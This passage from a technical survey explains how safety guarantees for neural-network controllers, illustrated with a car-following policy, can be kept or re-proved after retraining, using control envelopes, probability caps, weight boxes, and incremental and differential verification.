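The method needs an envelope to start, but the older proof may cover only a single rule, as the baseline's did. If the proof's invariant does not depend on that rule, the engineers can extend the proof by working out every action that preserves the invariant. For the car, this takes a few lines of algebra. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) also distinguishes safety tied to a fixed policy from invariant sets that do not depend on one control law.

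Software can help find the envelope. *CESAR* (2023) starts from a model with blanks for the conditions on each action, and fills them with formulas. In its example of a train that must stop before a given point, braking is always permitted, and acceleration is permitted only when the remaining distance is large enough. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) addresses the same problem for games between a controller and its environment. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) prompts language models to suggest safe strategies for such games, though each suggestion still needs a proof.

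Another option is to bound how far the network departs from the old controller. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) calculates the worst-case difference between a network-controlled system and an ideal reference system. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) shows that a network approximating a safe control law keeps the system close to safe, with a deviation that depends on the approximation error.

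This suits a network that imitates the old controller, but the car's policy is supposed to behave differently. If the car starts 50 m back at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the baseline keeps the gap at 11 m or more, so a policy whose gap always stays within 5 m of the baseline's would be safe on that trip. If the car starts 10.1 m back at the same speed, the baseline stops closing when the gap is 10 cm, and a deviation of 11 cm could cause a collision. A single tolerance for all starting states would have to be almost zero, which would rule out the shorter gaps that the training was meant to produce.

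### Safe policies that fail the query

Any network that passes the query is safe, but the query can also reject safe networks. If the engineers had proved only an envelope based on the baseline's doubled distances, a network that accelerates gently at 14 m and 10 m/s would fail, even though the car needs only 11.1 m of room. Replacing that envelope with the stopping condition removes this false alarm. A closing car that breaks the stopping condition has too little room to brake afterwards, so in this model any envelope that allowed it would be unsafe.

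A network can also fail the query because of states it never visits. Suppose a policy always starts braking at 30 m but outputs nonsense at 10.3 m. It may never reach 10.3 m on an ordinary trip, but the query covers that state because it lies in the invariant. The engineers could try a smaller invariant that requires enough room to stop when braking at only 3 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that excludes all gaps up to 16.7 m, including 10.3 m. But the network must always keep the extra room, so coasting requires 17.7 m instead of 11 m. A cautious policy might pass this query and fail the original one, while a policy that follows closely might do the reverse. The guarantee also covers fewer starting states.

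The invariant also excludes some harmless starting states. Because it squares the speed, it treats a car 9 m behind the same way whether the gap is growing or shrinking at 10 m/s, and excludes both cases. A separate proof could cover the car that is falling back.

On the highway, the envelope has to allow for the worst the car ahead might do. An action outside the envelope may end in a crash only if that car brakes hard at the wrong moment. Someone who assumes gentler traffic could prove a looser envelope safe, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

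### Readings that differ from the state

The car's query treats the radar as perfect. If its gap readings can be wrong by up to half a metre, the monitor formula must hold for the true gap, although the network receives only the reading. The worst case is the smallest gap consistent with the reading, so the engineers can subtract half a metre from the reading in the monitor formula. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, full acceleration then requires a reading of about 11.9 m instead of 11.4 m. The invariant must still refer to the true gap, so the query has to include readings up to half a metre below the braking boundary.

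In the highway model, the network does not receive some quantities, including the other car's current acceleration and the time since the last decision. Prebet and colleagues required the monitor formula to hold for every possible value of these quantities, then proved a simpler, equivalent formula that uses only quantities the network receives. Their network also received data on up to three further cars, and they assumed that each of these cars was slower than the one ahead of it. The proof does not apply if real traffic violates that assumption.

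Errors also arise inside the controller, since a computer rounds its calculations and an actuator does not deliver exactly the commanded force. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) includes such disturbances in the safety proof by modeling control as a game in which one player chooses the action and an opponent perturbs sensing, actuation and computation within limits. An envelope that remains safe against this opponent leaves a margin for the difference between the verified network and the one that runs in the car.

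Camera images are much harder to handle because the monitor formula is written in terms of distance and speed, whereas the network's inputs would be pixels. To write the query, the engineers would need a formula describing every image that a given gap and speed could produce, in any weather and behind any vehicle. They can instead have a separate component estimate the gap and speed from the images, and verify a policy that acts on these estimates. The guarantee then depends on a proven limit on the estimation error, which cannot be derived from the envelope.

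## Carrying a guarantee over by limiting how far training may go

The envelope check comes after training, as verification does in the pipeline that Marzari and colleagues describe, so a network can finish training and then fail. Two other methods start from a policy that already has a guarantee and work out, before training, how far training may change it. Every policy within that limit also has a guarantee, whatever reward the training uses. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) mentions a practical reason to want this, which is that US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow pre-planned updates to a model only if the developer can show in advance that they are safe.

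The first method limits how much more probable each action may become. The second limits the network's weights.

### A cap on each action's probability

SPoRt, the method of Cloete and colleagues, starts from a *base policy* that draws its actions at random. Test runs with this policy give an upper bound ε on the probability that a run violates the property. SPoRt then requires that, in every state, the new policy be at most α times as likely as the base policy to take any given action.

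Suppose that in some state the base policy accelerates 10% of the time, coasts 60% and brakes 30%. With α = 1.1, the new policy may accelerate at most 11% of the time and coast at most 66%, which leaves at least 23% for braking. Probabilities must add up to one, so α cannot be below 1, and when α is 1 the two policies are identical.

Let T be the number of decisions in a run. (In the car's formulas, T was the time between decisions.) The probability of a particular run is a product:

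P(run) = P(start) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀, a₀) × … × π(a_{T−1}|s_{T−1}) × P(s_T|s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the other factors belong to the environment. Changing the policy changes only the T factors with a π, and each grows by at most α. No run can therefore become more than α^T times as likely. Adding up all the runs that violate the property gives

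P_new(violation) ≤ α^T × P_base(violation) ≤ α^T × ε.

With continuous states and actions, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. The environment's factors are the same on both sides, so the engineers don't need to know them. The confidence level is the same as for the bound on the base policy.

### What the cap assumes

The environment and the distribution of starting states must stay the same, though the full theorem relaxes this a little. If no starting state becomes more than α₀ times as likely, the bound grows by a factor of α₀, and a similar cap can cover changes in how the environment responds. This helps when the environment is random and the odds shift slightly, but not if the running example's brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5. In that model each action leads to exactly one next state, so weaker brakes lead to states that previously had a probability of zero,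 and no finite cap on how many times likelier a state becomes can cover them.

Both policies must also be random. The baseline controller is deterministic and only coasts or brakes, so no value of α would let a new policy accelerate gently. The new policy can't become greedy after training either. If the base policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution, always choosing a single value would make the ratio infinite, so the car would have to keep drawing random accelerations on the road.

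If the base policy has a proven violation probability of exactly zero, the bound is zero for every α and every T, so the cap does not weaken the guarantee. A base policy that picks at random among the actions in the control envelope has this property. A capped policy takes only actions that the base policy could take, so this is the envelope argument restated in terms of probability. Test runs cannot establish that ε is zero, however many succeed.

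### How loose the bound is

Cloete and colleagues attribute the looseness to multiplying every action's probability by α at once, which would make the probabilities add up to α. They say the bound is exact only when α = 1, which seems too pessimistic. Suppose a run fails only if the policy picks a risky action at both of two decisions, and the base policy does so 10% of the time at each. Its failure probability is 1%. If the new policy picks the risky action 15% of the time at each decision, the most that α = 1.5 allows, its failure probability is 2.25%, which equals the bound of 1% × 1.5².

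No one can derive a smaller bound from ε, α and T alone. But in many tasks only a few decisions affect safety. If the outcome depends on a single decision, the probability of failure rises by a factor of at most α, while the bound still includes a factor of α for every decision in the run.

### Enforcing the cap

Training produces a *task network* that may exceed the cap. At each decision, SPoRt replaces the network's distribution over actions with the closest one that respects the cap, a step called projection. Cloete and colleagues assume that both policies draw each component of the action from a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a single component, the largest ratio between the projected policy and the base policy is

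(σ_base/σ_proj) × exp[(μ_proj − μ_base)² / (2(σ_base² − σ_proj²))],

and it must not exceed α. The formula applies only if the projected distribution is narrower than the base distribution. A wider one would make extreme actions more likely by a factor with no upper limit.

SPoRt finds the closest permitted distribution by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This takes a few milliseconds per decision, and the base policy can take over if the solver fails. The guarantee covers the projected policy, not the task network alone, so the installed controller includes both networks and the solver. All three belong in the inventory.

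The cap leaves training little room to change the policy. Suppose the base policy's acceleration has a standard deviation of 1 m/s² in some state. Under the formula, the mean can move by at most 0.08 m/s² with α = 1.085, and by about 1.2 m/s² with α = 5. Doubling the base policy's standard deviation doubles both figures, which is why Cloete and colleagues recommend a base policy that explores widely. But a car that accelerates more erratically may also crash more often, which would raise ε.

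Ordinary PPO also limits how much an action's probability changes, but only softly, and only relative to the policy from the previous round. If each of ten rounds makes an action 20% more likely, the action ends up about six times as likely. Projected PPO, the training algorithm in SPoRt, always projects back towards the original base policy and runs only the projected policy. Its learning step compares the task network's action probabilities with those of the projected policy that collected the data, and stops rewarding changes that take their ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. This keeps the network from drifting far beyond the cap and learning to drive in ways the projection never allows.

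Training executes only the projected policy, so the bound also covers the training runs. But it applies to each run separately. In the experiment below, Projected PPO trained for 30,000 steps, or roughly 2,100 runs of average length. A bound of 0.05 per run would allow about 100 failures during training.

### The robot and the hazard

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on the simulated robot mentioned earlier, which had to reach its goal within a time limit. They trained the base policy with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.25 for entering the hazard, and encouraged it to keep its actions varied. About 10,000 runs then gave ε = 0.009, with a one-in-ten-million risk that the true probability is higher.

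Training allowed up to 100 decisions per run, but the finished base policy needed only about 14 on average. A shorter time limit reduces the exponent T but raises ε, because slow runs then count as failures. As a compromise, the limit was set to T = 21.

They then trained task policies to reach the goal quickly. One policy learned without regard for the hazard, and they projected it with SPoRt afterwards. The others learned with Projected PPO, one for each value of α. They tested each projected policy in 1,000 runs.

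The bound rose from 0.009 at α = 1 to 0.1 at α = 1.12, and reached 1, which is too high to be useful, near α = 1.25. Bounds calculated from the 1,000 test runs stayed near 0.025 over the same range. At α = 1.12, successful runs took 13.7 decisions on average instead of 14.0, an improvement of 2.1%.

At α = 1 the new policy is the same as the base policy, and the test bound is higher only because it comes from a tenth as many runs. The figure of 0.025 therefore does not mean that the new policies were less safe than the base policy. Up to about α = 1.05, the bound fixed before training is lower than the one from 1,000 fresh runs. Above that, testing the new policy gives the tighter bound.

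Results at larger values of α show how much keeping the guarantee slowed the policy. With α = 100, the policy from Projected PPO needed 12.0 decisions, 14.3% fewer than the base policy, and its test bound was still about 0.025. The projected policy that ignored the hazard in training needed only 11.3, but it violated the property far more often. The cap therefore seems useful for training cautiously even when α is far too large for the guaranteed bound to be meaningful, but the only evidence of safety then comes from tests after training.

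### A budget for longer runs

To keep the violation probability at or below a chosen limit, the engineers can solve the bound for α:

α = (limit/ε)^(1/T).

The table uses ε = 0.009 and a limit of 0.05, and the car makes a decision every 0.1 s. The last column applies to a base policy whose acceleration has a standard deviation of 1 m/s².

| Decisions per run | Driving time | Largest α | Largest change in mean acceleration |
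|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2.1 s | 1.085 | 0.08 m/s² |
| 100 | 10 s | 1.017 | 0.017 m/s² |
| 1,000 | 100 s | 1.0017 | 0.0017 m/s² |
| 36,000 | 1 hour | 1.00005 | 0.00005 m/s² |

These figures are optimistic, because ε would also rise in a longer run as the base policy has more chances to fail. A limit of less than 2 mm/s² on the change in average acceleration is too tight for a car to learn to follow more closely. The ratio bound suits short tasks with few decisions, such as one parking manoeuvre, but not a car that follows traffic for an hour.

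The engineers could train in stages, testing each new policy and using it as the next base policy. Each stage would need thousands of fresh runs. Every projection also narrows the distribution, so later stages would have less room to change the policy.

### A box of safe weights

SafeAdapt, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, restricts the network's weights to a box formed by an interval around each weight's current value. Once a proof shows that every network with weights in the box chooses safe actions, training may search anywhere in the box.

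The engineers first supply a function that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. In the grid worlds, it labels moves as unsafe if they could lead straight to a hole or a poisoned apple. For the car, the monitor formula could label every acceleration that the envelope forbids as unsafe. The envelope's proof would guarantee that a network that avoided those accelerations in every state was safe for unlimited time. Anisimov and colleagues suggest a similar extension that takes the labels from a *shield*, a filter that blocks unsafe actions while a system runs.

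A program then lists every safety-critical state with its safe actions. The list includes states the policy does not visit, because training changes which states it visits, and a certificate based only on visited states could go out of date with each update. The starting network must already be safe in every listed state. Otherwise, no box exists around it and the procedure stops.

To check a box, SafeAdapt uses bound propagation with the state fixed and the weights varying. If a unit multiplies an input of 2 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, its output lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If the next layer multiplies that output by a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the result lies between 0.72 and 1.32. Continuing to the last layer gives a range for each action's score. If some safe action's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every unsafe action, every network in the box chooses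 a safe action in that state.

The ranges are valid but often too wide. If the scores of two actions both include the output of that first unit, that output cancels in their difference, but the calculation still allows for a difference of up to 0.4 in either direction. Such errors accumulate with depth, so the proof may fail for a box in which every network is safe.

### Looking for a useful box

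SafeAdapt searches for the box with the largest volume that passes the check. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed the search method for classifiers and other models that learn one task after another. The method widens the intervals step by step, adds a penalty whenever the safety condition fails, and checks the final box separately. Each check takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once on each listed state.

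The largest box may not be the most useful. In one search by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. The later growth seems to have come from weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights the next task needed were almost fixed. The researchers therefore save boxes during the search and choose among them during training.

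Depth causes a related problem, because a small interval in an early layer widens the ranges in every later layer. The search therefore tends to give early layers very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network, the early layers may become effectively frozen, leaving only the last ones able to learn.

Even a large box contains only a small fraction of the safe networks. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's behavior but may move its weights far outside the box.

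### When the greedy action must be safe

A greedy choice jumps from one action to another as the weights change, which makes it hard to use in a gradual search. SafeAdapt replaces it with a smoother quantity, the total probability of the safe actions. Anisimov and colleagues prove that if a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(1 + M), the greedy action is safe.

If the M safe actions have a total probability above M/(1 + M), their average exceeds 1/(1 + M), so at least one of them does too. The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(1 + M), so the most probable action must be safe. For example, if three safe actions have a total probability above 75%, at least one has more than 25%, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 25%.

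States can have different numbers of safe actions. SafeAdapt takes the largest number found in any critical state and applies its threshold everywhere. This is sound because M/(1 + M) increases with M, but it can make the threshold strict. If the car chose among 71 accelerations from −5 to 2 m/s² in steps of 0.1, a critical state could have up to 70 safe actions, and the threshold could reach 98.6% even in states where full braking is the only safe action.

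Some safe networks fail this test. In the earlier example with one safe action at 25% and four unsafe ones at 18.75% each, the greedy action is safe, but its probability is below the 50% threshold. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same number greater than 1 makes the greedy action more probable without changing which action it is. In this example, a factor of five raises the safe action to 51%. SafeAdapt includes such a factor in its calculation, so the threshold is less restrictive than it first appears.

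### Training inside the box

Training can use any algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step. After each update, the program moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. For example, if a weight must stay between 0.75 and 0.85 and a PPO update raises it to 0.91, the program lowers it to 0.85. Every version of the network, including those from partway through training, is then safe on the original task when it acts greedily.

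PPO draws actions at random while it learns, so the theorem does not cover the training runs themselves. SPoRt's bound, by contrast, covers random actions during training but cannot cover a greedy policy later.

Anisimov and colleagues state that the box is not guaranteed to contain a good policy. In their grid worlds it usually did, though there was the loss on the largest lake mentioned earlier. Those worlds have a few dozen squares and four moves, and the engineers can label every move correctly. The car has infinitely many states, so a certificate for a grid of gaps and speeds would not cover the states between grid points. Bound propagation can in principle handle a range of states and a range of weights together, but the resulting ranges would be even wider and the box smaller. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

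Another option is to sample the states. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify average performance on a sample of held-out examples and subtract a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so even a box that passed on every example would guarantee correct choices in only 95.2% of cases. That may be acceptable for a classifier, but it is weak for a controller. The guarantee would also apply only to the distribution that produced the sample, and that distribution changes as the policy learns to drive differently.

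### Choosing between the two methods

| | Policy-ratio cap | Box of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A random policy with a bound from test runs | A network that is safe in every critical state |
| Knowledge of the environment | None, but it must stay the same | The unsafe actions in every state |
| States | Finite or continuous | Finite |
| Action choice | Random | Greedy |
| Guarantee | A bound on the probability of a violation per run, with a confidence level | No action labelled unsafe, in any state |
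| Effect of longer runs | The bound grows exponentially | None |
| Measured cost | 2.1% faster at a bound of 0.1, against 14.3% with α = 100 | A reward of 0.88 on the largest lake, against 1.00 without the box |

Anisimov and colleagues write that methods like SPoRt cannot give guarantees in advance and need resource-intensive evaluations of the updated policy. This is not quite fair to SPoRt, which needs many runs of the base policy but gives its bound on the new policy before training starts. They also object that the bound becomes uninformative over long runs. This is correct, and it rules out SPoRt for the car.

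The box gives a much stronger guarantee than SPoRt, but that guarantee depends on the labels. If the labelling function misses an unsafe action, any network in the box could take that action and still be certified. SPoRt needs no labels because it relies on the outcomes of test runs. In the running example, engineers who already have an envelope also have the labels, but they would still need a first network that passes the query and a way to extend the box to continuous states.

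### Other limits on updates

An older approach limits the average change in a policy rather than the change in each action. For example, a 2017 result from a method called constrained policy optimization bounds how far the expected cost can exceed its limit after an update of a given size in KL divergence. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) builds on this result and proves that a stronger safety term in the training objective tightens the bound. But Cloete and colleagues object that expected discounted cost is a different quantity from the probability of a violation. With a typical discount of 1% per step, a collision after 100 steps counts only 37% as much as an immediate one.

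*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the limit as training collects data. The algorithm starts from a set of policies already known to be safe. Two policies that differ only slightly in every state must perform similarly, so it can add close neighbours of safe policies to the set, then neighbours of those. The proof covers only policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of suitable policies. The algorithm may therefore fail to reach a better policy on the far side of an unsafe region, just as such a policy may lie outside SafeAdapt's box.

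*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from a known safe policy. Its method runs only that policy while estimating the quantities needed for later training. With high probability, every policy it runs and the one it returns satisfy the safety constraint.

These guarantees all require a safe starting policy. *VESPA* instead starts with an unsafe tree-shaped policy, changes it without limiting how far the changes may go, and uses a verifier to check each result. Engineers whose first network has no guarantee yet also have nothing to carry over, so they must check the network itself.

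## Checking the network's single decisions for every state in a region

A *network verifier* is a program that analyzes a whole range of inputs at once, whereas no set of test inputs can cover every gap and speed in even a narrow range. It checks one decision at a time and doesn't model the road or the brakes. Marzari and colleagues consider such single-decision tools the most mature available for learned policies.

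### The query and its three answers

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and searches for an input in the set that produces a forbidden output. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can go forward, turn left or turn right. The input set contains every sensor reading that noise could produce when an obstacle is directly ahead, and the forbidden outputs are those in which "forward" has the highest score. For the car, the control envelope determines the forbidden outputs.

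The search can end in a proof that no input in the region violates the property, or in a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it once. It can also end undecided if the verifier runs out of time or its bounds on the output are too rough. Tools usually print "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a counterexample because they treat the violation as the condition to satisfy, so new users can easily misread "sat" as a pass.

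A verifier is *sound* if every proof it reports is correct. It is *complete* if it decides every query when given enough time.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose that at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car's policy computes

a = ReLU(p − 11) + ReLU(11.5 − p) − 0.8,

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The engineers require a to be at most 0 for gaps from 11.0 to 11.4 m, because full acceleration is unsafe there. The envelope does permit gentle acceleration in most of that range. The stricter rule has the advantage of being linear, so any standard verifier accepts it.

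Bound propagation works the same way for a range of gaps as it does for the ranges of weights in SafeAdapt. The first row of the table gives the result for the whole range of gaps at once, and the other two rows give the results for its two halves.

| Gap | ReLU(p − 11) | ReLU(11.5 − p) | Output a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 to 11.4 m | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.7 to +0.1 |
| 11.0 to 11.2 m | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
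| 11.2 to 11.4 m | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.5 to −0.1 |

The first row leaves the query undecided because the upper bound is above 0. An output of +0.1 is impossible, though, because it would require the first unit to be at 0.4, which happens at 11.4 m, and the second to be at 0.5, which happens at 11.0 m. The calculation allows this output because it treats the two units as if they could vary independently.

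Splitting the range at 11.2 m reduces this error. The output is at most −0.1 on each half, and every gap in the range lies in one of the halves, which proves that the rule holds throughout. The proof also covers a gap of exactly 11.0 m, where the envelope forbids coasting but permits −0.1.

The network's true output is −0.3 everywhere in the range, because the first unit rises exactly as fast as the second falls. For a piece w metres wide, the upper bound is −0.3 + w, so the verifier can prove the rule on pieces up to 0.3 m wide. If the true output were −0.05, it would need eight pieces of 0.05 m each. If the true output were exactly 0, the network would still obey the rule, but these bounds could not prove it, however narrow the pieces. A policy that has learned to use up its safety margin is therefore likely to be harder to verify, even if it is safe.

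### Exact solving and its cost

An exact solver treats each ReLU unit as "on" if its input is at least 0 and "off" otherwise. Once every unit is set to on or off, the network is a single linear formula.

The two units in the example can be on or off in four combinations. They can't both be off, since the gap would have to be below 11 m and above 11.5 m. If just one is off, the gap is outside the range in the query. In the remaining case both are on, which gives a = (p − 11) + (11.5 − p) − 0.8 = −0.3. The solver has proved the rule without splitting the range of gaps.

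A network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁸¹ for the aircraft networks described earlier, which have 270 units. Solvers skip most combinations, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with n. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

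The reason is that a ReLU network can encode satisfiability, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. A typical condition is "x or y or z is true". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then ReLU(1 − x − y − z) is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails, and replacing x with 1 − x expresses "not x". A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, but x − ReLU(2x − 1) detects these values because it is positive there and 0 at both ends.

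A network that adds up all these terms outputs 0 exactly when its inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do. This limit concerns the worst case. Many queries about trained policies take only seconds, but the network's size alone is not enough to predict which ones will.

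### Better bounds, and branch and bound

The verifier gets better bounds if it carries formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the example, both units are on for every gap from 11.0 to 11.4 m. If the verifier keeps p as a symbol, the two terms cancel and it obtains −0.3 without splitting.

Units that are on for some inputs and off for others need an approximation. For gaps from 10.8 to 11.4 m, the first unit's input x = p − 11 runs from −0.2 to 0.4, and its output never exceeds the straight line (2/3)(x + 0.2). Substituting that line for the unit gives an upper bound of −0.1 on the whole network's output, compared with +0.3 from plain ranges.

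In this case the network's true maximum output is −0.1, at a gap of 10.8 m. But at that gap the envelope requires braking at about 1 m/s² or more, so the network is unsafe there even though its output is below 0. The engineers need a suitable rule for every part of the invariant. At a closing speed of 10.1 m/s, coasting requires a gap of 11.21 m, so a query that covers both 10 and 10.1 m/s needs a stricter rule than one that covers only 10 m/s.

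*Branch and bound* combines quickly computed bounds with splitting. The verifier bounds the network's output over the whole region. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the region, bounds each part and repeats this on any part that is still undecided. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when the verifier has proved the rule at every leaf. During the search, it also runs the network on individual inputs, since a single violation disproves the rule.

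The verifier can split the range of an input, as in the table, or it can split a unit into its on and off cases. Splitting inputs suits the car's policy, which has two inputs, but not a policy that takes an image with thousands of pixels. Splitting a unit removes the approximation error at that unit. Once every unit has been split, the bounds are exact, so in principle the search always ends. The order of the splits greatly affects speed, and verifiers choose it by rules of thumb.

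The strongest current tools work this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the winner, α,β-CROWN, as combining linear bounds with branch and bound and running on graphics processors.

### The same network after more training

Suppose further training changes the last constant from −0.8 to −0.4. The range of outputs becomes −0.3 to +0.5, which leaves the check undecided. But running the network at 11.0 m gives 0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, so 11.0 m is a counterexample.

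The engineers should compare any counterexample with the original envelope, because the query used a stricter rule. Here the counterexample is a real danger, because a car that accelerates at 0.1 m/s² for one step and then brakes at full force needs 11.02 m. From 11.0 m, it hits the car ahead at about 0.45 m/s. At 11.2 m, the same acceleration breaks the simplified rule but is harmless. The new network breaks that rule across the whole 40 cm but violates the envelope only in the first 2 cm.

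### Starting from the old search tree

The old proof included a search tree, and *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* describes a tool, IVAN, that starts the new search from the leaves of that tree. The leaves together cover the whole region, so if the verifier can prove the rule at every leaf for the new weights, the proof for the new network is complete.

In the car example, the old tree has the two halves of the range as its leaves. Suppose training changes the last constant slightly, to −0.72. A search from scratch takes three calculations, one for the full range (at most +0.18, undecided) and one for each half (at most −0.02, proved). Starting from the leaves takes two. If the constant changes to −0.65 instead, the bound on each half is +0.05, so neither is proved. The verifier then splits each half again, and the bound of −0.05 on each quarter completes the proof.

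IVAN also removes splits that did little to tighten the old network's bounds, and it favours splits that worked well. In a small example in the paper, starting from scratch takes nine bound calculations, starting from the old leaves takes five, and starting from the shortened tree takes three.

IVAN was tested on networks whose weights had been rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers (quantisation). Its average speed-up (geometric mean) over the same verifier starting from scratch was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The largest speed-up was 43 times, on a query whose tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28. For image classifiers, the speed-up was 1.9 to 4.4 times with 16-bit rounding and 1.3 to 2.0 times with the coarser 8-bit rounding.

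Larger changes removed the benefit. The researchers also altered every weight at random and measured the speed-up on five image classifiers.

| Random change to each weight | Speed-up over starting from scratch |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

A value below 1 means IVAN was slower than a fresh search. At 10%, this happened for four of the five networks, because the verifier reused splits that no longer helped.

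### Margins that cover small weight changes

IVAN bounds every leaf again, which Wei and Liu (2021) try to avoid in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. They consider networks that keep learning after deployment, such as one that adapts its predictions to a particular driver, so verification must run in real time. In their experiments, computing output ranges took up to 99.4% of the running time. They therefore calculate a margin in advance, and the old result still holds as long as no layer's weights have changed by more than that margin. If the change is too large, the verifier can still reuse the ranges for any layers that training did not change.

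An *interval network*, in which each weight is a range instead of a number, provides such a margin. Suppose the last constant in the car's network may be anything from −0.8 to −0.7. On each half of the range of gaps, the two units add up to at most 0.7, so the output is at most 0. This one calculation covers every network whose constant lies in that interval. If an update changes the constant to −0.72, the engineers only have to check that the weights are still within their intervals.

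An update to −0.65 falls outside the interval. The network is still safe, with a true output of −0.15, but the verifier has to bound the output again. SafeAdapt uses the same kind of calculation for its box of weights, but it keeps training inside the box, whereas here training may leave the intervals at any time.

Wei and Liu report speed-ups of up to 100 times across a set of methods, some of which handle changing inputs instead of changing weights.

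### Bounding the difference between two networks

*Differential verification* bounds how much the new network's output can differ from the old one's. If the old output is at most −0.1 and the new one exceeds it by at most 0.08, the new output is at most −0.02.

Bounding each network separately and then subtracting gives loose bounds on how much their outputs differ. When the last constant changes from −0.8 to −0.4, the plain ranges are −0.7 to +0.1 for the old output and −0.3 to +0.5 for the new one, so subtracting them only places the difference between −0.4 and +1.2. Comparing the networks unit by unit gives the exact difference in this case. The hidden units are identical in both networks, so their differences are 0 and the outputs differ by exactly 0.4.

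*NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) gives a less trivial example, comparing a network with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. The network has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden layers of two units. Bounding each network separately gives a range for the difference in their outputs from about −21.8 to 21.1. ReluDiff, an earlier tool that compares the networks layer by layer, narrows this range to −3.11 to 2.56.

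NeuroDiff narrows the range further, to between −1.65 and 1.18. It uses sloping bounds for the difference between two ReLU units and gives some of these differences their own symbols, so that errors can cancel in later layers. In tests on 49 networks, it was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff. Both networks must have the same layout of units, but connections can still be pruned, because removing a connection is the same as setting its weight to 0.

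*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) introduced a newer tool, VeryDiff. For proofs that two networks' outputs differ by less than a fixed amount, its median speed-up over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons. Its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold on pruned networks that classify particle jets from CERN's collider.

The advantage disappears for queries about whether both networks rank the same output first, which for a policy means taking the same greedy action. Teuber, Kern and colleagues argue that this is a fundamental limit of differential verification. At least part of the difficulty arises near states where the old policy switches from braking to coasting. The scores for those two actions are almost equal there, so a tiny difference between the networks can reverse their order.

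"Revisiting Differential Verification: Equivalence Verification with Confidence" proposes a weaker property than full agreement between two networks: they must choose the same class only where the original network is confident enough in its choice. The paper's tool, VeryDiff, proved this property for more than four times as many queries as the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN did. For a car policy, such a proof could show that an update leaves clear-cut decisions unchanged, but it would not cover close decisions about whether to brake.

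### Reusing effort and reusing the conclusion

IVAN reuses the tree from the old verification but proves the property for the new weights. An unsuitable old tree can therefore slow verification, but it cannot make an unsafe network pass. Even if the old verdict was wrong, the new proof is valid as long as the old tree's leaves cover the whole region.

Engineers who rely on a margin accept the new network because an earlier calculation already covered it, so any error in that calculation carries over. Differential verification also relies partly on the earlier calculation, because it adds a new bound on the difference between the networks' outputs to the old bound on the output. Both approaches require the same region and rule as before. For example, if someone has changed the input normalisation, the old bound may apply to different gaps.

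| Method | What it reuses | Best-supported changes | Reported speed-up | Result of a large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN | The old splits | Quantisation | 2.4 and 3.8 times on average | A slower search |
| Weight margins | The old proof | Gradual updates | Up to 100 times | A new calculation |
| NeuroDiff | The old output bound | Rounding and pruning | Up to 1,000 times | No conclusion |
| VeryDiff | The old output bound | Pruning | Median above 300 times on one family of networks | No conclusion |

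The speed-ups in the table are measured against different baselines, so they are not comparable. IVAN's are relative to verifying the updated network from scratch, which is the comparison the engineers care about. NeuroDiff's are relative to an older tool for bounding differences. VeryDiff's are relative to a general verifier that had to prove two networks equivalent, a task the engineers could avoid by checking the new network against the envelope.

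### Changes made by reinforcement learning

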